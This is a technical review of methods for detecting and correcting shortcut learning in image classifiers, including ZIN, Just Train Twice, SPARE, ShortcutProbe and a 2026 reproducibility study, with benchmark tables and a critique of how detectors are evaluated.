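| Injury fits | Stamp fits | All files | Injury first, office A | Injury first, office B | Stamp first, office A | Stamp first, office B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 510 | 240 | 270 | 272 | 238 |
| yes | no | 90 | 60 | 30 | 48 | 42 |
| no | yes | 170 | 80 | 90 | 68 | 102 |
| no | no | 30 | 20 | 10 | 12 | 18 |

If the dataset doesn't record the office, the insurer has only the "all files" column, which is the same for both histories. The insurer can tell the histories apart if it knows which office each file came from. If the injury came first, the injury fits in 300 files at each office, while the stamp fits in 320 at A and 360 at B. If the stamp came first, the stamp fits in 340 files at each office, while the injury fits in 320 at A and 280 at B.

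This comparison assumes that clerks at both offices respond to the real reason in the same way. The insurer could also stamp new files at random and check whether approvals rise. Or it could look up when staff added each stamp and note.

Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They define the features a model should use as the direct causes of the label. Whenever some other feature correlates with the label, a different causal account that includes such a feature among the causes fits the data exactly as well as the true one. A method without outside information can still give the right answer, but only if its assumptions happen to suit the data.

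They demonstrated the problem with handwritten digits in two colours. In one dataset, shape determined the label, apart from some noise, and colour was the shortcut. In the other, the roles were reversed. In the test images, the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Test accuracy, shape is the cause | Test accuracy, colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the true cause only | 72.1% | 85.0% |
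| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, environments given | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features whose best predictor is the same in every environment, and it did well on both datasets. EIIL infers the environments from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained model. It relied on shape in both datasets, but shape was the real signal in only one. Learning from Failure, which also works without being given environments, relied on colour in both.

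### Time and place as substitutes for environments

ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, needs no ready-made environments but does need extra information about each example, such as its date or location. A small network uses only this information to sort the examples into groups, two by default. The method then trains one shared predictor and a separate predictor for each group, and it minimises

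shared predictor's loss + λ Σ (shared predictor's loss in group *k* − loss of group *k*'s own predictor).

If a feature relates to the label differently in each group, the separate predictors do better and the sum grows. ZIN chooses the grouping that makes the sum as large as possible, then looks for features that keep it small even under that grouping.

This works only if the extra information adds nothing about the label once a predictor has the real features, and if every shortcut's link with the label changes under some grouping. The proof covers selecting features from a list and some linear models, but not deep networks in general.

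Grouping examples by their labels breaks the first condition. If all approved claims are in one group and all rejected claims are in the other, each group's own predictor is always right, so even the real features look unstable. Grouping by the hour of a blood test would also be a poor choice when predicting survival, because the hour reflects doctors' worries that the test results don't capture.

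ZIN's results depended on which extra information it used. In a test of recognising land cover types in Africa after training on the rest of the world, ordinary training reached 58.3%, while ZIN reached 66.1% using location and 62.5% using climate data. Climate itself helps predict land cover, which probably explains the weaker result.

In the test on photographs of faces, the model had to recognise smiles, and gender was the shortcut. The worst test accuracy was 47.6% for ordinary training and no better for ZIN when it was given one attribute of each face other than gender. With seven such attributes, including youth and glasses, ZIN reached 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for invariant risk minimisation with gender given. The extra attributes therefore provided much of the benefit of shortcut labels, although somebody still had to annotate those attributes.

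### Early mistakes

Learning from Failure (2020) and Just Train Twice (2021) look for examples that contradict a shortcut. Both assume that a network learns the shortcut before the real signal, and therefore that the examples it gets wrong early in training are mostly exceptions to the shortcut.

Just Train Twice trains a first model briefly, collects the examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model in which each of those examples counts several times. Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that emphasises the examples it already finds easy, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut. The second gives each example the weight

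*w* = *L*₁ / (*L*₁ + *L*₂),

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the two networks' losses on that example. If the second network's loss is 0.5, an example on which the first has a loss of 2 gets a weight of 0.8, and one on which the first has a loss of 0.1 gets 0.17.

In the insurance files, a first model would probably learn the stamp, because it is the stronger clue, and misclassify 120 files. If Just Train Twice counts each of these six times, the second model learns from the equivalent of 1,400 files. The stamp now matches the label in 680 of them (49%) and the injury in 1,050 (75%), so the second model switches to the injury. This is the right correction if the injury came first, but if the stamp did, it replaces the real reason with the shortcut.

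Wrong labels can also mislead these methods. Neither feature accounts for 30 of the 120 misclassified files. Some of these may be mislabelled, but Just Train Twice multiplies their influence by six too. Rare examples have a similar effect. A network that has seen few scans of children may misclassify them early in training even though no shortcut is involved.

If the shortcut holds for every training example, there are no exceptions to find. This happened in the EEG recordings where each kind of picture had its own block, and fixing it requires recording new data with the pictures in a different order.

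### Clusters early in training

SPARE also relies on the early phase of training, but it groups examples instead of collecting mistakes. It trains a network briefly, then clusters its outputs within each class. For the rest of training, it draws examples from the small clusters more often. The method assumes that examples with the same strong shortcut soon get similar outputs and form a large cluster, while the exceptions form a small one.

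However, a small cluster does not always consist of exceptions. Suppose a hospital's mark usually accompanies disease. A healthy patient's scan with the mark gets outputs typical of sick patients, and so does a sick patient's scan wrongly labelled "healthy". Both may end up in the same small cluster of the "healthy" class, and SPARE would then give extra weight to the wrong label. If every sick patient's scan has the mark and no healthy patient's does, a program that looks for two clusters will still find two, perhaps mild and severe cases, and balancing them would not reduce the model's reliance on the mark.

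Heatmap clustering and the prototype-patch method also sort examples into clusters, but a person can inspect their output before anyone corrects the model.

### Features shared by different classes

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for shortcuts inside a trained network. Their idea is that when a model assigns examples of different classes to the same class, whatever those examples have in common is probably not a defining feature of that class. For example, if a model calls both a duck and a sparrow on a lake "waterbird", the shared feature may be the water. The method has four steps:

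1. Take data that the model wasn't trained on. Within each class, divide the examples into a half with high loss and a half with low loss, and keep those in each half about which the model is most confident. These form the *probe set*.
2. For each class, collect the probe examples that the model correctly assigns to it and the examples of other classes that it wrongly assigns to it.
3. Find a few directions in the network's internal representation that are enough to produce the same prediction for both kinds of example.
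4. Retrain the network's last layer so that it classifies the probe examples correctly but can no longer do so from these directions alone.

In step 3, the directions form the columns of a matrix **A**. The method projects each example's representation **v** onto them,

**s** = **A**(**A**ᵀ**A**)⁻¹**A**ᵀ**v**,

and adjusts **A** until the last layer gives the same answer for **s** as for **v**. A second term in the loss keeps **s** close to **v**, so that the directions describe something the examples actually contain. Step 4 then minimises λ*L*/*L*ₛ, where *L* is the loss on the full representations and *L*ₛ is the loss on the projections.

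The method can go wrong when different classes share a real feature. An old scar and pneumonia can both appear as cloudiness in the lung on an X-ray, so a model may confuse them because of a real sign of the disease. Wrong labels are more dangerous. If the dataset lists a sick patient as healthy and the model correctly answers "sick", the method treats the patient's signs of disease as something that sick and healthy people share, and may teach the model to ignore them. The method also misses a shortcut that holds for every example in the probe set, because the model makes no mistakes that could reveal it.

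Zheng and colleagues compared ShortcutProbe with other methods without giving any of them shortcut labels. One was Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer on balanced data. It normally balances groups defined by class and shortcut, but here it could balance only the classes. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Deep Feature Reweighting | ShortcutProbe |
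|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 80.3% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 45.6% | 40.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 22.0% | 60.4% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 67.0% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 58.5% | 68.3% | 76.6% | 79.9% |

ShortcutProbe came first every time, but its lead over Deep Feature Reweighting was substantial only for hair colour. The directions it found were plausible. On the bird photographs, one matched images with land in the background and the other matched images with water. On the faces, they matched men and women. UNMASK's patterns are readable lines of code, but someone has to inspect the images that match a direction to learn what it represents, and this is easier when they already expect a certain answer.

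In an experiment on the chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy was lowest when the team left out the projections in step 4, but the method still helped when the directions were random. Part of the improvement must therefore come from something other than detecting the right features. The method also needs a probe set that the model was not trained on. On the bird photographs, it brought little improvement when the probe set came from the training data, because the model already classified most of those images correctly.

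### Labels hidden in the validation data

A method that uses no shortcut labels in training can still depend on them when researchers choose its settings. Just Train Twice, for example, requires researchers to choose how long to train the first model and how much weight to give its mistakes. They usually try many combinations and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which they can calculate only if that set has shortcut labels. Zheng and colleagues note that earlier methods for inferring groups still need such labels to specify which bias to address. When they ran Just Train Twice without shortcut labels, it did worse than ordinary training at classifying hair colour.

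For ShortcutProbe, they instead chose settings by *worst-class accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any class, which requires only the task labels. This choice matters a good deal, because the values they considered for six settings allow 6,000 combinations. On the bird photographs, however, the validation set itself contains information about the shortcut:

| Group | Training images | Validation images |
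|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 |

A model that looked only at the background would classify 95% of each kind of bird correctly in the training data but only 50% in the validation data, so worst-class accuracy exposes the shortcut. This works only because the people who built the dataset knew the backgrounds and balanced them in the validation set. Worst-class accuracy would have missed the shortcut on an ordinary random validation set.

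Zheng and colleagues also took their probe set from half of this validation data, and the competing methods used the same half. Retraining on images with balanced backgrounds should weaken the shortcut with any method, which may explain why Deep Feature Reweighting did almost as well. The hair-colour result is better evidence for ShortcutProbe, because men make up about 6% of the blond people in both the training and the validation data.

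### Five corrections compared

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five methods for correcting image models, with very few exceptions to the shortcut to learn from:

- *Deep Feature Reweighting* retrains the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group.
- *Group DRO* retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with high losses.
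- *P-ClArC* finds a direction in the network's internal representation that separates examples with the shortcut from those without it, and removes that direction.
- *RR-ClArC* uses the same kind of direction but retrains the network to be less sensitive to it.
- *Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD) alters images until the model changes its answer. A teacher then decides whether the true class has changed. If not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

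The first four need shortcut labels. Delzer and Bender ran them once with the true labels and once with labels obtained through SpRAy, the heatmap-clustering method. They used five datasets, four of them in two versions of 1,000 images each. In the "symmetric" versions, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of images. In the "asymmetric" ones, the shortcut feature is rare in one class and equally often present and absent in the other. The rarest groups had only eight training images and two validation images. The table shows the average accuracy over the four groups in the test data, with true shortcut labels where a method needed them:

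| Dataset and shortcut | Uncorrected | Deep Feature Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness (symmetric) | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; planted watermark (symmetric) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender (symmetric) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
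| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colouring (symmetric) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colouring (asymmetric) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles; their size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD did best on six of the nine dataset versions, but the comparison favours it. Its teacher was a model trained on data with groups of equal size. Assembling such data requires shortcut labels, so CFKD indirectly received information that the other methods didn't. A human expert acting as the teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 altered images for each 1,000-image dataset. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so the study isn't an independent test of it.

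The teacher does give CFKD one advantage. According to earlier work by Bender's group, CFKD can correct a model even when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, because it creates its own. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, since the teacher's judgements are outside information.

The comparison put Deep Feature Reweighting at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend retraining on data that the model hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. Many models already classified those images perfectly, so retraining had almost nothing to correct.

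SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine versions. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers marked clusters by hand on plots of the data, already knowing which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results. Poor labels could also do harm. On the follicles, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% with SpRAy's labels, worse than with no correction.

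The validation data were as much of a problem as the labels. The team chose settings for the first four methods by average group accuracy, and when a group has two images, one image changes that average by 12.5 percentage points. On the symmetric squares, where SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, RR-ClArC scored seven points higher with them than with the true labels. Gaps of this size between methods may therefore be due to chance. Ordinary validation accuracy would not have helped either, since the uncorrected model for the symmetric tissue images scored 99.0%.

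The study didn't test Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice, SPARE or ShortcutProbe, but one result is relevant to methods that look for mistakes. Seven of the nine uncorrected models classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions to the shortcut. Just Train Twice would have found no mistakes in those models unless someone had stopped their training earlier, and choosing when to stop usually depends on labelled validation data.

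### Scoring a detector with planted shortcuts

Researchers can plant a shortcut by adding a mark to images or by selecting images so that an existing feature predicts the label. They then know which examples are exceptions to the shortcut and can compare a detector's output with them.

The choice of score matters because exceptions are rare. The symmetric version of the smiling dataset contains 20 exceptions among 1,000 images. SpRAy found 13 of them and wrongly marked 29 other images as exceptions. Its labels were 96.4% correct, but a program that marked no images as exceptions would have scored 98%. A useful report would give the share of exceptions that the detector found (65% here) and the share of the images it marked that were real exceptions (31%).

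A good score on a planted shortcut may not carry over to natural ones, because planted shortcuts are often simple. SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect for background brightness, but the team could get no usable labels for gender, which shows in many parts of a face. Even a small change to a planted shortcut can matter. The original work on SpRAy used a watermark as an example of what the method could find. SpRAy did much worse in Delzer and Bender's version, where every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied, though the tiny groups probably contributed to this.

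Natural shortcuts can also be hard to separate from the real signal. Growing follicles tend to be larger, so size and growth stage are linked in reality, not only in the dataset. To label size as a shortcut, researchers had to choose a cutoff between "small" and "large", and many follicles were close to it. The "true" shortcut labels are therefore partly arbitrary, unlike the position of a planted mark, which is known for certain.

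A benchmark can also mark a detector wrong for finding a real artefact that nobody planted. In the tissue data, SpRAy grouped some images by a black bar covering part of the picture. The bar appeared in only one class, so it could have served as a shortcut, and a hospital auditing its own images would want to know about it. But the researchers were looking for the hospital's colouring and counted the result as a failure. In the hair-colour data, SpRAy often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender.

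A more demanding test would use copies of the data with planted marks of several strengths, and other copies with no planted mark. The person running the detector shouldn't know which copy they have, because in a real audit nobody can tell them what to look for or whether there is anything to find. Someone would also have to examine anything unexpected that the detector flags before counting it as a false alarm.
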